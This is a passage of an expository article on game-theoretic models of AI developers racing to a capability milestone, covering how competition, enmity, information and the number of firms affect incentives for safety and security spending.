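# Incentives to invest in security and safety when AI developers race to a capability milestone

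## Racing to a milestone and competing to launch products

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to decide how much to spend on preventing those systems from causing harm and on protecting them from theft and sabotage. Self-interest is part of the reason to spend, since an accident or a theft would hurt the developer too. But a rival may catch up while a developer tests its model, and economists have tried to work out how much this competitive pressure lowers, or in some circumstances raises, the amount a self-interested developer is willing to spend.

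In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier," which meant slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several other American AI developers soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount the episode in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and point to an obstacle to slowing down, since each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it does. How serious this obstacle is depends a good deal on what the firms are competing for.

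### A finishing line or a market

In a milestone race, the first developer to reach a fixed capability gets most of the reward. The capability might be automated AI research or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, defines the finish line as an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The prize is how much more a developer gains by winning the race than by losing it.

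In launch competition, companies compete to release products and earn rewards from sales over time, and later entrants still earn something. Being early helps here too. The first-mover advantage is the lasting gain in market share or profit from releasing before a rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this advantage to reputation, to the data, hardware and talent that an early company can capture, and to customers who find it costly to switch.

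A large developer is usually in both kinds of competition at once, selling today's model while working toward a much more powerful one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes both in one model. Two teams go through W development rounds. In each round they divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speed, and the team that finishes first wins a prize B. If b is 4 and B is 10,000 after 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and sales hardly matter. With a small prize and a large market, the model describes something close to launch competition.

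A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that military AI is an open-ended accumulation of capabilities with no finishing line, and that knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds competitors up. This may well be right about the technology, but a developer that believes in a finishing line will still act as if there were one, because its incentives depend on what it believes.

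One difference between the two kinds of competition is when developers earn money. A pure milestone race pays only at the end, so a month of extra testing puts the whole prize at risk if a rival is close behind. In launch competition, the developer loses a month of sales, plus the customers who permanently switch to a competitor. This loss is smaller, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

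Milestone races and product competition also differ in what the developer in second place gets. In the simplest milestone races, the loser gets nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further. It models countries racing to AGI, where the follower faces the same risk of total loss whatever it does and has no control over the outcome, so even a slim chance of controlling AGI by moving first is better than waiting. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that one country's restraint does not make disaster less likely. If it does, waiting has some value. A company that launches a product second is far better off, because it can sell to customers the first company has not reached and can see what goes wrong. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may even hold back to learn from a rival's experiment instead of running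 their own. Lawfare adds that AI products show few network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it and can lock in an early leader.

When developers compete to launch products, customers can reward those that invest in safety. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that people fly and buy food because they expect safety testing to have worked, and that greater certainty about AI models would raise demand for them in the same way. This incentive covers harms that buyers can see and would suffer themselves. It does much less for the victims of intimate images that an AI system generates without their consent, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the victim is not the person who pays for the system. A developer racing to a milestone may have no buyers to satisfy until the race is over. An outside authority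 could demand safety in their place, as happens with vaccines. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) points out that a vaccine maker must show evidence of safety before it can collect its prize, whereas the winner of an AI race can in most cases deploy without doing so.

Product launches and milestone races also differ in whether a developer can undo a mistake. A company can patch a faulty chatbot or pull it from the market, and it can limit the damage by starting with a small group of users. Formal models of milestone races mostly assume that a disaster can't be undone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in the first AI race model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the winner enjoys the benefits only if it avoids disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.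 Some real product releases can't be undone either. A developer that publishes its model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever copies them run the model) cannot recall the copies.

### Safety effort and security investment

Safety effort is the time, money or computing power a developer spends to make its own system less likely to cause harm. It includes testing a model before release and researching why models misbehave. Security investment is spending that protects model weights, research findings and systems from theft and sabotage.

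Investments in safety and security create different incentives because they benefit different people. If a developer's safety tests catch a model that would have helped someone build a weapon, most of the people protected have never paid the developer anything, and its rivals are protected too. Securing the model's weights also protects the public, since a thief might misuse them, but it gives the developer a private benefit by protecting its lead, which is how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival. A bigger prize makes that lead more valuable and its theft more damaging. The same race could therefore weaken the motive to invest in safety while strengthening the motive to invest in security. However, security rules also slow researchers down, and a developer that is far behind has less worth stealing.

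*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* treats safety and security together, describing a company that speeds up by cutting its investment in "safety, security, and impact evaluation". This raises the company's expected rank in the race and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to make the same cuts. In the worst case, this race to the bottom continues until winning is barely worthwhile. The reasoning applies directly to safety, but it applies to security only if the time saved is worth more to the company than the added risk of losing its lead through theft.

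Most formal models leave that condition aside because they cover only safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a team can follow safety precautions or ignore them. Gan's model divides a developer's computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Neither model treats security separately, so applying their results to theft would require further argument.

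### The vocabulary of the models

The models come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a competitor's gains minus its costs, so a developer that spends 2 billion dollars on a model and earns 5 billion has a payoff of 3 billion. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. If two developers both skip a month of testing, and each would do worse by being the only one to test, their choices are an equilibrium, even if both would be better off if both tested.

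Discounting means valuing future money less than money today. At 5 percent a year, 100 million dollars due in ten years is worth about 61 million today, so discounting alone gives a developer some reason to hurry, even without a rival.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides, as when a faulty AI system disrupts a hospital and patients bear most of the harm. Hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's example a hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, gives a probability of disaster of about 11 percent. (The figure falls short of 12 because a disaster in March leaves none to come in June.)

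The hazard externality is the part of the added risk from one developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a simple version with two players, each of whom would lose D in a catastrophe. The pair would lose 2D, but each player weighs only its own D when deciding whether to deploy. A player can therefore care about its own ruin and still be less careful than the pair together would want.

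In a repeated game, the same competitors face the same choice more than once and can react to what happened before. A developer that releases an untested model may find that its rivals later stop testing too, and that prospect may keep it careful. A one-off race has no later round in which rivals can retaliate.

### What patent races left out

Economists developed much of this theory decades ago to study patents. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, distinguishes "tournament" competition in research, which has winners and losers, from competition in which a firm's costs fall smoothly as it does more research. The race to a milestone is a tournament. Competition to launch products falls between the two, since late entrants earn something but being first can still bring a jump in profit.

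In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, several identical firms each decide once, at the start, how much to invest. The investment buys a discovery rate, x, which is the chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that the firm has not made it yet. (Economists call this a hazard rate as well, although here the event is a success.) The first to discover receives V and the others receive nothing. Vickers writes the expected payoff as

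xV / (r + X) − c(x)

where X is the sum of all the firms' discovery rates, r is the discount rate and c(x) is the cost of the research. A firm's chance of coming first is x/X, and the expected wait for the discovery is 1/X.

Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 100 million dollars, and the discount rate is 5 percent a year. If each firm has a discovery rate of 10 percent a year, the expected wait is five years and the race is worth 40 million to each firm before costs. If one firm doubles its rate, the expected wait falls to three years and four months, the faster firm's expected gain rises to about 57 million, and its rival's falls to about 29 million. In this example, more than 11 million of the faster firm's additional 17 million is a transfer from its rival, and less than 6 million comes from having the patent sooner.

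Whether extra rivals lead each firm to invest more or less can depend on how a model treats research costs. In Loury's model, firms pay for research in one sum at the outset. Each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, because its chance of winning shrinks, but the discovery still comes earlier. Lee and Wilde found in 1980 that if firms instead pay for research as they go, each firm's research rate rises with the number of rivals. Vickers cautions that these results don't flatly contradict each other, because a lump sum and a running cost are different things.

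Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their effort over time and gave the firm that finishes second a payoff as an imitator. A larger reward for the innovator speeds every firm up and a larger reward for the imitator slows them down, so research goes fastest under perfect patent protection, when the imitator gets nothing. Vickers points out that some of Reinganum's results depend on the unusual assumption that firms discount their research costs but not the prize. Still, the finding about imitators suggests that good security could have the unwanted side effect of speeding up a race. If security keeps followers from copying a leader, it acts partly like a patent and gives every competitor more reason to try to finish first. The parallel is loose, because a developer has to pay for its security, while Reinganum's firms get their protection free.

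In Loury's and Reinganum's models, a firm's past research does not improve its present chances, so no firm can pull ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected that such a contest is hardly a race. If experience does improve a firm's chances, and both firms would lose money by staying in to the end, a tiny head start can be enough to make the follower give up, provided that the follower cannot leapfrog the leader. If it can, perhaps because the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay, firms that are nearly level compete hard.

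*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reaches a similar result for an indivisible prize. In its model, which has no uncertainty about how research will turn out, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds that uncertainty and finds that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. For AI, this would mean that the gaps between developers matter as well as their number, and that a rival close behind the leader affects the race more than one far behind.

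The patent models leave out research that endangers every competitor, as Fudenberg and Koh observe of this literature. Reinganum's paper includes a date labeled "Doomsday", but it is only a fixed end date, unaffected by how fast the firms work. In Loury's model, firms invest more than would be best for them jointly and too many of them enter, which duplicates effort and wastes money. In an AI race with a shared hazard, the same excess speed could also destroy the prize and everything the losers had.

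## A single race with one winner: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of a shared disaster to a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford released it as a short report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Gan credits the model with showing how the value of finishing first can weaken incentives for safety.

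Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety, because the other teams never finish their AIs.

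A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and every team receives 0 in a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage. Enmity therefore need not involve hostility, and even bitter rivals would take few safety risks to build a new fighter jet first, since coming second would do them little harm. At the other extreme, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed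 unacceptable.

In effect, e is the prize (the difference in payoff between winning and coming second) as a fraction of the difference between winning and disaster. Doubling every payoff would therefore change nothing. A bigger prize makes the race more dangerous only if it raises this fraction, so that second place is relatively closer to disaster.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader wins with safety s, the rival expects (1 − e)s. To win instead, the rival must make up for its lower capability by setting its own safety just below s − D, and it would then expect almost s − D. Undercutting the leader pays if

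s − D > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the leader chose safety of 0.7, the rival could win with safety just under 0.5. It would then expect a payoff of about 0.5, compared with 0.35 from losing. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival expects 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to undercut. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is 1, the rival gets nothing from losing, so a leader with the same lead chooses safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

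The leader would choose complete safety if it were alone, because it would lose everything it hopes to win in a disaster. The rival's own recklessness stops it from doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the rival's safety in this equilibrium as (1 − e)D/e, which is 0.2 in the first example and zero in the second. In both examples the two scores are then equal, so the leader would lose the race if it added any more safety.

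Under these assumptions, anything that narrows the lead makes the leader less careful. If a rival stole enough to halve the lead, for example, the leader's safety would also halve. Two evenly matched teams take no precautions at all, even if their enmity is slight, and disaster is certain. It is hard to believe that real developers would behave this way, and the result comes from the assumption that the tiniest advantage in score decides the race.

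### More teams and more enmity

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does. Raising μ lowers the risk in every version of the model. As μ approaches zero, skipping precautions becomes almost the only way to get ahead, and the teams end up taking none.

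If capabilities are public and μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster among n teams is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the average capability gap between the top two, from a third to a sixth. A close second is also important in Harris and Vickers's patent-race models, but there the leader responds by working harder and has no safety to give up.

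More teams mean more danger in this model, except that they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the model's formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout. With two teams, public capabilities and μ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A merger also removes a competitor.

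Sharing the prize would have a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, so a firm that loses misses out on less. Suppose the firms pledge half, value the donations as highly as their own profits and start with an enmity of 1. Their effective enmity falls to 0.5, and a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The pledge works only if the losers believe that a winner with enormous new power would honor it.

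### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The first case is plausible because a team may know exactly how much money and talent it has without knowing how hard AI is to build.

A team in this position can only compare its expected gain with its expected loss. If it cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

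For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest in both columns, which is why Armstrong and colleagues describe knowledge of capabilities as an information hazard. Knowing only one's own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's. Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak, so a dangerous outcome requires every team to be weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. As μ grows, races in which every team is weak become rare faster than races between close teams, and public information becomes more dangerous than private information.

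Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this result by adding luck. Their two contestants are states, and each has a performance, k, equal to its capability minus its safety. The first state's chance of winning is

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88 percent chance if m is 10. The 2016 model is the limit in which m is infinite and the better performer always wins.

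Adding luck removes the odd prediction that evenly matched rivals choose zero safety. The equations with luck imply that two equally capable states, each aware of the other's capability, choose safety of 2/(em), where e is enmity, or complete safety if 2/(em) is more than 1. With enmity at 1 and m at 10, they choose safety of 0.2, compared with zero in the original model. A small cut in safety no longer guarantees winning the race, so each state has less reason to make one.

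Luck also changes whether public or private information is more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less hard if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only if the race is decisive. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public information is riskier when m is above about 6, and private information is riskier below that. At that threshold, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning.

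If this is right, disclosing capabilities helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, but may do harm near the end. A developer that publishes its progress would also need to know which stage it was in. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat m as fixed and known to both sides, though they suspect it rises during a race, as they think it did during the development of the atomic bomb.

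Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate the effects of information with historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. American officials believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race, whereas the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 set off an intense race between two programs that were close in capability. These cases are weak evidence for the mechanism because there is only one for each combination of the gap between rivals and the information they have, and the missile case is more about the size of an arsenal than about skipped precautions.

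Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser tests dangerous systems during the race, its precautions matter too. They find that both states then choose less safety, because part of the benefit of each state's precautions goes to its rival. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and both states contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is when it would have chosen complete safety under that assumption.

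A state also takes fewer precautions if its opponent is less worried about disaster than it is. A developer could therefore cut its safety because of a rival's values, even while caring just as much about the outcome.

A longer lead may not bring more safety if the laggard can deploy a dangerous system of its own. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states racing for risky technology, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. In the 2016 model, a laggard that far behind would be harmless.

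### A prisoner's dilemma between states

Teams in the 2016 model choose how careful to be, but they cannot agree to slow down. Debates about international agreements often use a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but they would both do better if they cooperated than if they both defected. If AI development has this structure, a promise to be careful gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking it.

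Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this would be true of two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the expected harm from accidents, misuse or conflict.

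Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The expected payoffs are then as follows:

| Cost of acceleration | Both at baseline | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 each | 74 for the faster, 26 for the slower | 50 each |
| c = 30 | 60 each | 54 for the faster, 6 for the slower | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country should accelerate whatever the other does, since 74 is better than 60 and 50 is better than 26. Both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When c is 30, a country that expects restraint should also hold back, because 60 is better than 54. It should still accelerate if it expects the other to, because 30 is better than 6. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

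(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before accounting for the added risk, and is 24 in this example. If c is larger than the left side, the countries face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

The table also shows why a country always accelerates against an accelerating rival. It incurs c in either case, so restraint doesn't make it safer and only lowers its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Their model also assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, that exactly one country develops it, that governments direct their companies' choices and that both countries view the payoffs the same way. The last assumption is a strong one for the United States and China, which may disagree about how dangerous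 AGI is.

Revenue before AGI arrives can ease the dilemma. In a second version of the model, countries stick to one pace for many rounds and earn interim returns, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. In the example with c at 10, a country that accelerates alone makes a net gain of 14 when AGI arrives. If p is 0.9, mutual restraint is stable as long as a country earns about 1.6 more per round under restraint than it would by accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, the difference has to be more than 14. This helps only if careful development is more profitable in the meantime, which is far from certain when customers want the most capable product.

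A RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. It concludes that in the dominant equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

### When a disaster also ruins the winner

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, disputes the popular version of the argument. It responds not to the RAND report but to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who claimed in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because breaking out would be too tempting. It mainly argues that a country that builds an uncontrollable AI destroys itself along with its rival, so racing alone may be worse than not racing. Katja Grace had made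 a similar case in several earlier posts, and she restates it in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), writing that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

In the post's model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses, and the first superintelligence can stop any later one. If neither side builds, both get zero. If both build, each is equally likely to win. A winner who keeps control gains exactly as much as the loser loses, but with probability q the winner loses control, which is a catastrophe for both sides.

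A side that builds alone gains the prize with probability 1 − q and suffers the catastrophe with probability q. If the catastrophe is R times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than a mutual pause when

q > 1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will help. RAND's coordination game has the same structure.

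The two models are therefore more alike than their titles suggest. In both, a disaster hurts the winner, and either game can result, depending on the numbers. The two sides of the debate differ in how large they assume a developer's own expected loss from a disaster is, compared with what it gains by racing while the other holds back. Anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the loss is smaller than the gain.

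The models treat that loss differently. RAND's model subtracts c from a prize that the winner still collects. In the post, losing control wipes out the prize, so a higher risk also reduces the reward for winning. This is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. Countries that choose caution over racing still get AGI in RAND's model, but not in the post's.

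Nobody can measure R, and reasonable people could put it on either side of the threshold. The post cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and describes a ratio of 9 as conservative. A commenter replied that individual decision-makers might see victory as a chance to escape aging and death, which would make winning worth much more to them. Also, the relevant risk is the one that follows from a developer's own decision to build, and a leader who thinks rivals are more reckless may consider it low.

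In the post's model, the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because it compares building alone with a mutual pause, and a side that builds alone cannot lose the race to its rival. But the fear of losing still affects how sure a side must be that its rival will pause. With the post's payoffs and R at 9, if the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, pausing is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is at least 45 percent likely to pause. At 11 percent, just above the threshold, it would need to be about 90 percent sure. A stag hunt mainly needs verification, rather than the enforcement a prisoner's dilemma needs, but near the threshold the verification would have to be very good.

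The post's author accepts in the comments that if a losing side's AI can also cause a catastrophe and the risk is high enough, pausing could be the best choice even against a rival that builds. This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that spreading the risk across both sides makes them less careful. The results differ because staying out removes a whole source of danger in the post, whereas the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model are already in the race and can only reduce their share of a common risk.

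Mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so observing that developers are racing does not show which game they are in. Two developers who would both prefer to stop could behave exactly like two who would cheat on any agreement. All of these models also assume that the race ends when somebody wins, an assumption that Fudenberg and Koh drop.

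## The prize, the shared risk and the number of competitors

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can be as safe as it likes, and the only drawback of more safety is finishing later. Real developers also have a limited supply of chips, researchers and money, and whatever they use to move faster isn't available for safety. Two models from 2026 start from this shortage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let each firm split a budget between speed and safety, and ask how the split changes with the number of firms. Gan holds safety effort fixed and asks why developers move as fast as they do.

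### Sharing a fixed pool among more firms

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe that harms every firm. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

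Safety spending makes a firm's own AGI safer, but this matters only if the firm reaches AGI first, which happens one time in n when n equal firms compete. Speed lets the firm win in cases where a rival would otherwise have won, which are the other n − 1 cases in n. As n grows, the firm is less likely to need its safety work and has more to gain from speed.

A simplified example with invented numbers has the same features. Suppose a firm that wins safely gets 100, the losers get nothing, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed. If it wins, the probability of catastrophe equals the share of its budget that it spent on speed. In equilibrium, each firm spends (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its budget on speed:

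| Number of firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

With two firms, each has a 40 percent chance of winning safely and a 20 percent chance of losing 100, so its expected gain is 20. A firm with no rival would spend almost nothing on speed, because the example leaves out discounting and the firm could take as long as it needed.

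### Racing for a prize of negative value

Each firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI falls as the number of firms grows, and eventually becomes negative. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size. Firms still race when there are more competitors than this, even though they expect a net loss.

The critical size in the example is three. With four firms, each has an 18 percent chance of winning safely and a 27 percent chance of losing 100, so on average each is 9 worse off than if nobody ever built AGI. But a firm that quit while its three rivals carried on as before would do even worse, with an expected loss of 27, because it would face the same 27 percent risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize.

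Dziuda argues in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The article suggests this is why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars on it. They also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. This explanation fits the behavior, but so would a simpler one, that each executive trusts their own company to be more careful than the others.

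A voluntary pause would be hard to maintain in the example because a firm that broke it could take its time, build AGI safely and collect the whole prize. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. In the LessWrong post discussed earlier, by contrast, building AGI is equally dangerous however slowly a country goes, so going ahead alone may be a mistake.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, players can't lower the risk by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy. The size does matter when a firm can make its own system safer. If each firm lost 200 instead of 100 in a catastrophe, the four firms in the example would cut their spending on speed from 27 to 20 percent of their budgets. They would still race, and each firm's expected loss would rise from 9 to 20.

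### When extra resources make firms safer

Many proposals for slowing AI would limit developers' access to computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe at its arrival reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then do more safety work alongside their capability research.

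With discounting added, the example shows that bigger budgets can strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in safety, depending on the number of firms. A firm that moves money from safety to speed accepts more risk to try to end the race now instead of letting it continue. With two firms, each expects to gain if the race continues. Bigger budgets bring that gain closer, which makes it worth more today, so a firm has more to lose by taking the extra risk. With four firms, each expects a loss if the race continues, and bigger budgets bring that loss closer. Each firm therefore becomes keener to finish first and at least have a chance of the prize.

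If budgets are tiny and AGI is far off, firms in the example spend about 25 percent on speed, regardless of how many firms there are. As budgets grow, that share falls toward 20 percent with two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises toward 27 percent with four.

Dziuda therefore recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In a market with few firms, a limit on computing power could increase the risk at arrival, although it would still delay arrival. But nobody knows the critical size. In the example, it equals 2 plus the prize divided by each firm's loss from a catastrophe. If the loss is ten times the prize, three firms are already too many, and if the loss is only a third of the prize, four firms are still below the limit. A regulator would have to know how the firms themselves weigh the prize against the loss, which is as hard to measure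 as the ratio R in the LessWrong post.

### Polborn's reckless developers

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Each developer in that model chooses how few restrictions to place on its technology, rather than how to divide a budget. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted system.

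A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore makes nobody safer and weakens its own position. It does better by loosening its restrictions until it matches the others. In equilibrium, every developer is as reckless as the one that values winning most, even if some want the prize much less.

Polborn gives a formula for the case in which the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is

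1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

where N is the number of developers and π is what winning is worth to the keenest of them, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. The exponent α measures how strongly the competition favors the stronger technology. Suppose π is 0.1, so that even the keenest developer fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win. The formula gives these probabilities:

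| Number of developers | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Decisive competition can make developers very reckless even when they hardly value the prize. Two developers are the worst case, and adding more makes each one more careful. With many rivals, making a system slightly stronger is less likely to change who wins, but as Polborn points out, a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others it kills.

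Both of Polborn's papers assume that a catastrophe hits everyone, but they disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a developer that loses the race can add to the risk. In the budget example, a firm's neglect of safety does damage only if that firm wins, which is unlikely when it has many rivals. In the 2025 model, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk whether or not it wins. The second assumption seems more realistic if systems can do serious damage during testing or internal use, before anyone has won.

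The result is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. It holds the keenest developer's desire to win fixed as the number of developers grows, but in practice each newcomer might be the most reckless yet. The figures also depend on the developers settling on the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium, in which they all drop every restriction, always exists because no developer can then lower the risk alone.

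### Three reasons to hurry

Neither of these models shows how large the effect of competition might be. Gan tries to estimate it by modelling three American labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. It always uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

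Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared. But it also spends more months at each level with a dangerous model in use. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, measured as the reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the whole takeoff period). When labs race at full speed, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, and one month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

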